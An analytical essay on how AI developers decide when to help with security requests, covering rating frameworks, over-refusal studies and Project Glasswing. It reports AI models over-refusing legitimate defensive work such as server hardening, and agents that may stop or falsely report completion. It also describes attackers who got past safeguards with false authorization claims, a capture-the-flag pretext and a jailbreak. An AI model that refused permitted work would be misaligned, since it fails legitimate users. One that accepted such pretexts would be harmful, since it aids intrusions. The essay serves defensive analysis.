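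The two estimates are not directly comparable, because one is the harm from a single malicious request and the other is the total benefit from many honest ones. Suppose that 1,000 honest users each gain 1 unit from an answer, and each malicious user does 400 units of added harm. Helping everyone then does more good than harm with two malicious users, but not with three. The framework covers the benefit, the harm and the number of honest users, but not the number of malicious ones, so the malicious share *p* can't be calculated from it. Linder and colleagues list the expected frequency of illegitimate use as a possible sixth property, and suggest that the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more than the frequency of legitimate use alone. The inequality (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH* supports this, since *p* depends on that ratio.

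### Four requests about one Python codebase

A developer can turn the ratings into a policy with a decision tree, a series of questions about the ratings that ends in compliance or refusal. Linder and colleagues give three examples. The strictest uses two dimensions and allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. The other two use all five dimensions and differ in how permissive they are.

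Irregular illustrates Offensive Action Contribution with four increasingly dangerous requests about the same private codebase. It does not rate these requests on the other dimensions, so the decisions below are estimates based on how the example policies treat similar requests.

| Request | Published contribution | Strict policy (estimate) | Most permissive policy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | Allow, if the policy applies at all | Allow |
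| Scan for OWASP Top 10 vulnerabilities | Minimal | Probably allow | Allow |
| Scan, and write an exploit for any flaw found | Meaningful | Refuse | Probably allow |
| Scan, write exploits, find targets online and attack them | Full or near-full automation | Refuse | Refuse |

The strict policy probably draws the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The partial answers OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give would stop at roughly the same point. The permissive policy draws the line between writing an exploit and using it on strangers. In the paper's sample decisions, the permissive policy allows several requests with a meaningful contribution and medium risk when the defensive benefit is at least moderate. An exploit for the user's own code could meet that test, because the owner can use it to check a repair. The intermediate policy allows such requests in the samples only when the benefit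 is significant and honest users make them quite commonly, so whether an owner gets an exploit could depend on how common the experts think such requests are.

The strict policy's decision on the plain scan is less certain, because its written rule accepts moderate benefit but one of the sample decisions refuses a request with low risk and moderate benefit. A low-risk scan with significant benefit would pass either way. If the experts rated the risk as medium because the code might belong to a bank, the model would refuse. Read literally, the rule would even block the syntax check, which has no defensive benefit, so a developer would presumably apply it only to security requests.

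Linder and colleagues do not recommend any of the three policies, and they acknowledge that the strict one would block many useful requests. For example, it would block a request to review an organisation's domain-name settings and suggest standard protections. The permissive policy would allow some risky requests, such as one to turn off security alerts for data transfers to chosen addresses outside working hours. An administrator might have a good reason for this, but a thief could use it to move stolen data without triggering an alert.

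### Why existing catalogues of attacks are not enough

Security teams already classify attacks in detail. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, grouped by purpose, such as gathering information or keeping access to a system. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and the security firm Mandiant's attack life cycle divide an attack into stages. A developer could use any of these to judge how far a request would advance an attack, but many attack techniques are also routine in legitimate system administration.

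Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests from earlier work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda. Both ask how to make software run automatically, one when a Cisco Meraki network device starts and the other when a user logs into Windows. All three taxonomies put the two requests in the same category. The new ratings separate them:

| Dimension | Cisco device | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
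| Offensive Risk | Medium | Low |
| Technical Complexity | Expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive Benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | Quite uncommon | Quite common |

Windows programs often start automatically for ordinary reasons, and antivirus software is likely to notice a malicious one. Detection is weaker on the Cisco device, and the task needs more skill. A developer could therefore reasonably help with the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

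The example also shows a weakness of the Defensive Benefit scale, which measures only improvements in security, while the benefit *B* to an honest user includes everything the answer is useful for. People have good reasons to run a program at login, but the strict policy refuses both requests because their Defensive Benefit is negligible. Expected Frequency partly makes up for this weakness, but the strict policy does not use it.

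### How far the ratings can be trusted

Experts made all the ratings by hand, which is impossible for a service that receives millions of requests. Linder and colleagues suggest training an automatic classifier on ratings from several experts. They report only minor disagreement about Offensive Action Contribution, but more about other ratings. For instance, their experts could not agree whether extracting data from one Windows password database requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. Expected Frequency is the most subjective rating because each expert relies on their experience at the organisations they have worked for. Linder and colleagues recommend using real traffic data instead.

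The published scales allow 1,600 combinations of ratings. Irregular also describes a simpler version with three levels per dimension and 243 combinations. Some of the paper's examples use labels missing from its scales, such as "primary execution", so a developer would have to settle the categories before training a classifier.

No one seems to have published a test of all five dimensions together. The closest is probably the test of Saebo and colleagues' four-point scale for proofs of concept, which they developed separately and which also measures how much work an attacker has left. Their experts often disagreed about the exact grade, but pairs of experts agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky, so a yes-or-no decision can be more reliable than the ratings behind it.

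The experts' grades also predicted how well AI agents could build exploits. MiMo V2.6 Pro, an open-weight model, succeeded on 18 of 24 tasks when given a proof of concept from the second-highest grade, and on 11 without one. A top-grade proof of concept raised its successes from 21 to 26 of 27 tasks. These results are good evidence that experts can estimate the remaining work well enough to be useful. They do not validate the ratings of harm, benefit or frequency, which are harder to test in a laboratory.

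Current safeguards do not seem to follow such a scale closely. GPT-5.6 Terra refused more of the higher-risk proofs of concept (13%) than the lower-risk ones (4%), as it should under such a scale. Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite, refusing 75.8% of the higher-risk ones and 93.0% of the lower-risk ones. A developer who rated requests by content could find and correct a pattern like this, even if the ratings were imperfect.

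### When a user admits malice

Ignoring stated intent seems wrong when a user says that the code is stolen. A policy that considers only content would still allow a plain scan of that code, because the scan is the same whatever the user says. OpenAI's Model Spec requires a refusal in this situation, and most people would probably agree with refusing.

Linder and colleagues mainly reply that intent is easy to hide, which is a good reason to distrust claims of innocence but not to disregard confessions. They object to relying *solely* on intent, and they suggest gathering more context to assess it better. A developer could therefore use the five ratings to cap the help any user can get, then give less to users who admit malice, without raising the cap for those who claim good intent.

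Suppose that 1% of users are malicious and one in 20 of them admits it, while one honest user in 10,000 writes something that looks like an admission, perhaps as a joke or while quoting an attacker's message. About 83% of apparent admissions would then come from malicious users, and refusing them would affect very few honest users. Attackers would soon learn to hide their intent, but they would then get only what the content-based policy already allows everyone.

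### Requests judged one at a time

The framework's more serious limitation is that experts rate each request alone. An attacker can split a plan into requests that each make a minimal contribution but together make a large one. Linder and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which safeguards on individual requests were not enough. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient" and recommend that developers also look for patterns across requests and limit what agents can do. They accept that even a framework for sequences of requests would detect only some such attacks.

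Taking the conversation into account has its own drawbacks. Yang and colleagues sent identical security requests to eight models with different conversation histories. The models complied fully with 75.3% of the ambiguous requests when there was no history, 57.8% with one history and 81.0% with another. In another test, on a mix of benign, ambiguous and high-risk requests, a conversation that worked through the task in stages reduced full compliance from 74.2% to 57.2%. Of the responses that changed from full help to refusal, 54.3% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 4.7% of those that stayed helpful.

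Some of this caution may be justified, since a series of questions can reveal a plan that a single question does not. But full compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180. Honest programmers often work in stages, so making a model more suspicious of long conversations will probably also make it refuse more legitimate requests.

Other models may not become more cautious. Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its earlier work as it moved from analysis to a proof of concept and then to an exploit. There were 41 refusals, compared with 44 when each stage started afresh, and the success rate on risky tasks was 6 percentage points higher. These differences could be due to chance, because this was a single run on 50 tasks. Even so, a developer should not assume that a model with access to the whole conversation will detect that the work is becoming more dangerous.

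### Adding the target and the user's identity

Neither the wording nor the technical content of a request shows whether the target is real. Jones and colleagues propose that AI agents inspect the target and consider what they find together with the user's stated intent before deciding whether to help. An agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid or transport systems, and would always help with practice exercises. Everything else would depend on context, which leaves most security work without a clear answer. Current agents rarely behave this way. Jones and colleagues ran 800 tests on real websites in these sectors, using a proxy to insert vulnerable pages. Agents recognised the setting and then refused in only 18 tests.

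Inspecting the target would help little with a plain code audit, because a folder of Python files has no live system to examine and stolen files look the same as the originals. Inspection would help more with the fourth codebase request, where the model itself attacks systems on the internet. Linder and colleagues do not yet distinguish giving advice or code from carrying out an action, but they propose adding this distinction as a separate property. A developer could then allow a model to explain an attack but forbid it to launch one.

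Irregular also suggests varying the policy with how thoroughly the developer has verified the user, from basic registration to full identity checks. The experts' ratings would stay the same, but the decision tree would differ. An unverified user might get the scan and suggested fixes under the strict policy, while a verified penetration tester could also get a working exploit under the permissive one. A developer could replace some refusals with partial answers, so that an unverified owner who asked for an exploit would still get the fix.

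## Stated authorization: a student defence competition and an espionage campaign

A penetration tester who has passed an identity check has given the developer some evidence of their role. Most users who say their work is authorized offer no such evidence. Linder and colleagues would ignore the claim, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives it some weight. Students defending computers in a competition have truthfully told models that they were authorized, and spies have falsely told a model much the same thing.

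### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students defend live computer systems while professional security testers attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 single requests from the event and AI models' answers to them. The researchers work at Scale AI, which evaluates AI models and supplies data for training them. Because every student had permission to defend the systems, the researchers count every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate user.

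The answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm unable to" or a mention of safety guidelines. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers that avoid usable detail as refusals, so a safe completion could count against a model in this study.

Other searches sorted the requests by their wording. One was for 11 attack words, including "exploit" and "payload". Another was for phrases that suggest authorization, such as "authorized", "our network" and "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in a security exercise.

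### What the models refused

The models refused 291 of the 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were more common when a request contained attack words, and also when the student mentioned being authorized:

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack words | 30.5% |
| Without attack words | 11.2% |
| With stated authorization | 21.8% |
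| Without stated authorization | 11.6% |
| With attack words and stated authorization | 50.0% |
| With attack words but no stated authorization | 28.7% |

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models most often refused requests about system hardening (43.8%), which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 22.7% of those about vulnerability assessment, the category closest to a code audit. They refused none about reading system logs.

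Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why stating authorization might lead to more refusals. An explanation may draw the model's attention to the sensitivity of a request. Models may also have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often use false ones.

The models were reacting to more than attack words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or stated authorization scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The published rates also imply that only about 120 requests contained an attack word, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so the other 250 or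 so must have had another cause.

### How far to trust the refusal rates

Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand to check the program that detected refusals. The program matched their majority verdict 80% of the time. It classed 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers classed 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

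This conclusion doesn't follow. The figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that 5 of the 100 it did not flag were refusals. The full data contain far more unflagged answers than flagged ones. If the same error rates apply there, the program wrongly flagged about 102 answers and missed about 105 refusals, so the errors nearly cancel. The overall rate of 12.2% could therefore be about right, even if a third of the answers counted as refusals were not.

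Comparisons between groups of requests are less reliable, because the program probably makes more mistakes on some topics than on others. For example, it searches for the phrase "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about hardening a server could easily use to describe network traffic. The program would count that answer as a refusal. This may partly explain why server hardening, such a harmless task, has the highest refusal rate.

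The search for stated authorization is also crude. It includes the word "defender", so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would apparently count as a claim to be authorized. Going by the published percentages, about 125 requests stated authorization and only about ten of those also contained attack words, so the 50% refusal rate for that combination represents about five refusals.

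### Whether the claim caused the refusals

Students who mention the competition may ask for riskier things than students who don't, which could explain the difference even if the claim had no effect. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests to remove the claim but keep the technical task. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, about ten fewer refusals.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the requests that models had refused. If they did not also rewrite the ones that models had answered, the refusal rate could only fall. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some refusals would probably have disappeared if the researchers had resent the original requests. They report no such comparison, which would have been the simplest way to find out how much of the fall came from removing the claim.

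In their example, a student wanted to train people for a competition with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama 3.3 refused the original request and answered the rewritten one. The inconsistency is a fault, but it's not obvious which answer was the mistake. The student asked for an attack tool, and a developer could reasonably want a model to treat that request with caution whoever sends it.

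### What real requests add to earlier tests

Many safety tests for AI models count every refusal as a success. Campbell and colleagues name three earlier benchmarks that measured over-refusal. CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, reports a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. It uses synthetic challenges modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

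Researchers who invent harmless requests decide how suspicious to make them sound, and the refusal rate depends heavily on that decision. The wording and mix of tasks in the competition requests came from defenders who were under attack, so these requests are better evidence of how often a model refuses to help defenders, at least for students in a contest.

But none of the competition requests came from malicious users, so they measure only one of the two errors, refusing honest users. Llama 3.3 refused the fewest students, but it might also have helped the most attackers. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they give no result, so it is also unclear how much the refusals hurt the teams.

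They expect refusals to do more damage when an AI agent defends a network without supervision. A student who is refused can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an agent may stop, or report that it has finished while the system is still exposed. The instructions for such an agent often state that it is authorized to investigate attacks, and statements of this kind were associated with more refusals in the competition.

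### What newer models do

All three models are from 2024, so their refusal rates are out of date. Newer models differ in how they react to stated authorization. Saebo and colleagues found that honest-sounding introductions made Claude Opus 5.5 more cautious and GPT-5.6 Terra less cautious.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 simulated attacks by four models, all presented as authorized penetration tests. None of the models persisted in refusing. Every run included the claim of authorization, so the result does not show how much difference the claim made. An automatic count in an earlier draft gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%, but those "refusals" turned out to be capacity failures in Anthropic's service.

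Newer models still refuse plenty of harmless work. Jones and colleagues built simple practice pages with deliberate flaws, displayed them at the web addresses of real organisations, and asked eight models to test them. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%. Nothing real was at risk, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 justified their refusals by citing the web address and an American computer-crime law.

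But when the researchers inserted flawed pages into real websites, both Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, and only GPT-5.2 refused more than half the time. A model that refuses too often in a harmless test can therefore still refuse too rarely in a dangerous one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful model on the practice pages, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to refuse rather than to good judgement about the target.

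Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refuses more legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model released that September, addresses stated authorization directly. It lists as a weakness that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5.

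### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

Anthropic has reason to worry about such claims. In mid-September 2025 it detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

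The attackers told Claude that the work was defensive testing by a legitimate security firm, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, from finding flaws to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems; Anthropic did not catch it by checking whether the security firm had permission. At the peak, Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

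Anthropic then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and expanded its detection to cover the new patterns. It also began work on systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. These changes mostly concern what accounts do over time. Anthropic has not said how many honest security firms its detection systems flagged by mistake, so the systems' precision is hard to judge.

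### Attackers who borrowed the students' story

Attackers have also obtained help by falsely making the same claim as the students. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini models declined to help a group linked to China find flaws in a compromised system, but gave useful information after the group said it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest. The group repeated the claim in many later requests. Another group, linked to the Iranian state, claimed to be a student working on a final project or someone writing a paper.

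Google's analysts point out that the first group's questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and the classifiers around it. It is still trying to work out how to tell honest users from malicious ones without making Gemini less useful.

These cases show that some attackers claim to be honest, but not how many do, because Google and Anthropic can describe only the attackers they caught and choose the most notable cases to publish.

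### How much a claim should change the estimate

The value of a claim depends on how often each kind of user makes it. Let *p* be the malicious share of the people who send a particular request, before taking the claim into account. The likelihood ratio is

*L* = (share of malicious senders who make the claim) ÷ (share of honest senders who make it).

If *p*′ is the malicious share among those who make the claim, then

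*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′) = *L* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

When *L* is 1, the claim changes nothing. When *L* is below 1, it is evidence of honesty, and when *L* is above 1, it is evidence of malice. With invented figures and a starting share of 1%:

| Malicious senders who make the claim | Honest senders who make the claim | *L* | Malicious share among those who make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
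| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 3.9% |

If 1% of users are malicious and attackers are four times as likely as honest users to claim authorization (a likelihood ratio, *L*, of 4), more than 96% of the people who make the claim are still honest. Helping them is better than refusing as long as *p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′), the ratio of malicious to honest users among them, is less than *B* ÷ *H*, the benefit of helping an honest user divided by the harm of helping a malicious one. If *H* is 50 times *B*, the model should help people who make no claim and refuse people who do only if *L* is more than about 2. If *H* is only twice *B*, *L* would have to be more than about 50.

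The likelihood ratio also depends on how models treat a claim of authorization. Rewarding the claim encourages attackers to make it, as the group that used Gemini did. Penalising it doesn't work for long either, because attackers tend to try several wordings, so they would notice the penalty and stop mentioning authorization. Honest testers who ask once would not know to leave it out, so the penalty would then fall mostly on them.

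A developer who ignores unverifiable claims avoids both problems, because neither attackers nor honest users have any reason to change what they say. If attackers have not yet adapted, ignoring the claims loses a little information, but that information would disappear as soon as the developer made much use of it.

### Whether the models in the competition were wrong

None of the students was malicious, so every refusal was a mistake in hindsight. The models could not verify this, so a fairer test is whether they followed a sensible policy for everyone who might send the same request.

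Campbell and colleagues regard the higher refusal rate for students who stated authorization as a failure to understand authorization. Their data leave some room for doubt, because only about 5% of the students' requests included such a statement. Nobody has measured how often attackers claim authorization, but if they did so in 20% of similar requests, *L* would be 4, and a model would be right to be somewhat more suspicious of people who made the claim. The true value of *L* could be lower, because honest users probably explain themselves more often when a request sounds alarming, and a student in a contest may see no need to explain.

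The answer matters only when helping an attacker would do real harm. Someone who wants to break into a server gains little from learning how to lock one down, so *H* is tiny and no plausible likelihood ratio would justify refusing. If the models refused close to 43.8% of hardening requests, they were clearly wrong. A password-testing tool is different because it would work just as well against a stranger's network. If attackers ask for it more often than students do, a refusal could be reasonable, whether or not the user claims authorization.

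Vulnerability assessment falls between these cases. For a request to list flaws and fixes, *H* is well above zero, but honest users benefit a great deal. A model that would otherwise help should probably still help when the user says "I'm authorized", unless attackers say it much more often than honest users do.

A user's claim can still affect what the model says, even if it does not decide whether the model answers. Campbell and colleagues mention the question of how a persistence mechanism works. Such a mechanism lets malicious software keep running after a computer restarts. If the user claims to be a defender, the model can concentrate on how to find and remove the mechanism. That answer is more relevant to an honest user and gives a liar little help with infecting a computer.

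### Evidence that is harder to fake

Some evidence is more informative than a typed claim because it is hard for attackers to produce or because the developer can check it. Suppose that 60% of honest users can pass some check, but only 3% of malicious ones can. *L* is then 0.05. If 1% of all users are malicious, the share is about 0.05% among those who pass and about 2.4% among those who don't. More than 97% of the people who don't pass are honest, so a developer who refused them all would mostly be refusing hobbyists, students and others who couldn't get the evidence.

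An identity check can establish who a user is, but not whether they have permission to test a particular system. A developer could ask a user to prove control of a website by placing a file on it, as other online services do. This would help with requests to test a live site, but less with source code, because a company's private code has no public address and anyone may look for flaws in open-source code without owning it.

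Genuine credentials do not rule out malice either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two university students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another. Both could truthfully have told Claude that they were students interested in security. An extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected real bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. A developer who relied on a record of bounty payments would have taken that person for a legitimate researcher.

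A good account history takes effort to build, but attackers can steal it. Anthropic found one political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a customer's account. The hacker mixed the malicious requests with the real owners' traffic. In such a case, treating the owner's good record as evidence of the user's honesty helps the thief.

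Behaviour over time helps distinguish attackers from honest users because an attacker has to keep acting like an honest user while carrying out the attack. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. The hacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, but also told it to delete logs and hide its command history. Claude objected that these instructions were "red flags", because honest bounty hunters need a record of what they did.

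This was good reasoning. If one in 1,000 honest testers asks for help hiding their tracks but one in ten attackers does, *L* is 100, and a malicious share of 1% rises to about 50% among those who ask. Although Claude could not check the original claim, the claim was useful because Claude could compare the later instructions with it.

Claude detected the contradiction, but the hacker changed approach and eventually jailbroke it. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests. Gambit Security, the company that discovered the operation, says the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data. Some of the supposed victims dispute this, and the national electoral institute says it has found no breach. A model that detects strong evidence of malice has to keep acting on it for the rest of the conversation, and the developer may need to record it so that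 the user can't avoid it by starting a new conversation.

Some behavioural signals are also becoming less informative. Several requests per second over a long period looked extraordinary in September 2025, but honest companies now use teams of agents too, so speed alone is weaker evidence of who is behind the work. Anthropic's investigators have found that a sophisticated attack no longer indicates a skilled or well-funded attacker, because AI lets a lone criminal run an operation that once needed a well-funded team. Combinations of signals will probably stay useful for longer. For example, a genuine testing firm may send requests just as quickly, but it should be able to name a client for every system it tests.

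Behaviour over time is least useful when a user makes a single request to audit some code. GTG-1002 had to keep using Claude for its attacks, which gave Anthropic a series of requests in which to detect them. Someone who has stolen a codebase can get a list of its flaws from one answer, just as its owner can. If nothing else is known about the account, the model should answer both as if neither had said who owned the code.

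## Project Glasswing and the case for giving defenders access first

A developer can avoid judging strangers one request at a time by deciding in advance who may use its most capable model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it believed could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

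### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced eleven partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and three sell network or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, test compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

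Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers from a model of this class, and it intended to test them on a less capable model.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

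### What the partners found

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model used.

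Outsiders can check few of these findings, because Anthropic and its partners keep the details secret until users have had time to install a patch. Security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic is asking people to trust it, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each open-source finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the finding's text. It reveals nothing about the flaw but would change if the text did, so when Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten them. This only partly answers Schneier, because the hash can't show that the flaw was real or serious.

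### How many flaws have a patch

The best public figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists the number of candidate flaws, reports to maintainers and patches. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded the number of reports and patches as of May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
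|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported roughly 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is probably too long, because some reports describe duplicates or harmless bugs that need no patch, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

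Most candidates have never had a human review. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, so that rate doesn't measure how many findings were new or needed fixing. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

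Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the program since it began and is much less impressed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, which may explain part of the gap. The ledger is also probably incomplete, since Garrity has found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But most of the reported flaws have no known patch according to either the ledger or the dashboard.

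Claude and the maintainers also disagree about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings of the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of "serious" flaws based on Claude's ratings may therefore be nearly twice as high as one based on the maintainers' ratings.

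### Where the idea came from

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that AI developers should consider how to control the use of their models, as well as which information to publish. A developer that publishes a model's files can't control what people do with them or take them back. One that keeps the model on its own servers can vet users, restrict requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Shevlane compares this to a laboratory that prints DNA for customers and screens each order in case someone wants to make a biological weapon.

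He also explains that releasing part of the information rarely works for dual-use technology, because a user knows either too little to use it at all or enough to misuse it. Code audits have the same problem, since the location of a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to the code's owner.

Structured access still requires deciding who gets in. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes "differential access", arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It recommends promoting lower-risk capabilities to everyone, distributing medium-risk ones in a controlled way that puts certain defenders first, and denying access to the riskiest by default. Project Glasswing falls near the restrictive end, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a short list of defenders.

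### How a head start should help

Software owners with a strong model can scan new code before releasing it and search old code before attackers have an equally good model. If the software is widely used, one fix protects everyone who installs it. The advantage cannot last, because other developers will build similar models and some may release them without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. A period when only defenders have the model is therefore valuable, provided they use it to fix vulnerabilities.

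Let *d* be the share of the flaws attackers would later find that defenders find first. Let *m* be the share of those that maintainers patch in time, and *u* the share of users who install the patch in time. The head start then removes this fraction of the danger:

*d* × *m* × *u*.

With invented values of 80%, 60% and 70%, the result is about 34%. If maintainers patch only 12%, roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known patch, the result falls to about 7%. A model that found every flaw would then raise it only to about 8%, because so few flaws would be patched.

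The formula treats all flaws as equally dangerous, so defenders can do better by repairing the worst ones first. Anthropic sensibly asks the outside firms to prioritize flaws of high and critical severity, but Claude's inflated severity ratings make those flaws harder to identify.

### Why companies patch faster than volunteers

Patching has gone much better where the people who find the flaws also own the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the vulnerabilities it reported. Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes patches. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard in November. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers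 and coordinated disclosure.

By May, some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In October, Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic had become a bottleneck too. According to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had been able to review about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities.

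The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to willing maintainers without human review. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

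Stenberg's experience at curl was worse. He had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November and analysed 34, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. curl is an unusually hard test because its maintainers already check it so thoroughly that few serious flaws may be left. Even so, Stenberg had to do the work of rejecting the bad reports.

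Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, had a much better experience. He told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit, because an engineer can then verify the flaw immediately. This is evidence that withholding proofs of concept can significantly hinder honest users, at least when they maintain complicated software.

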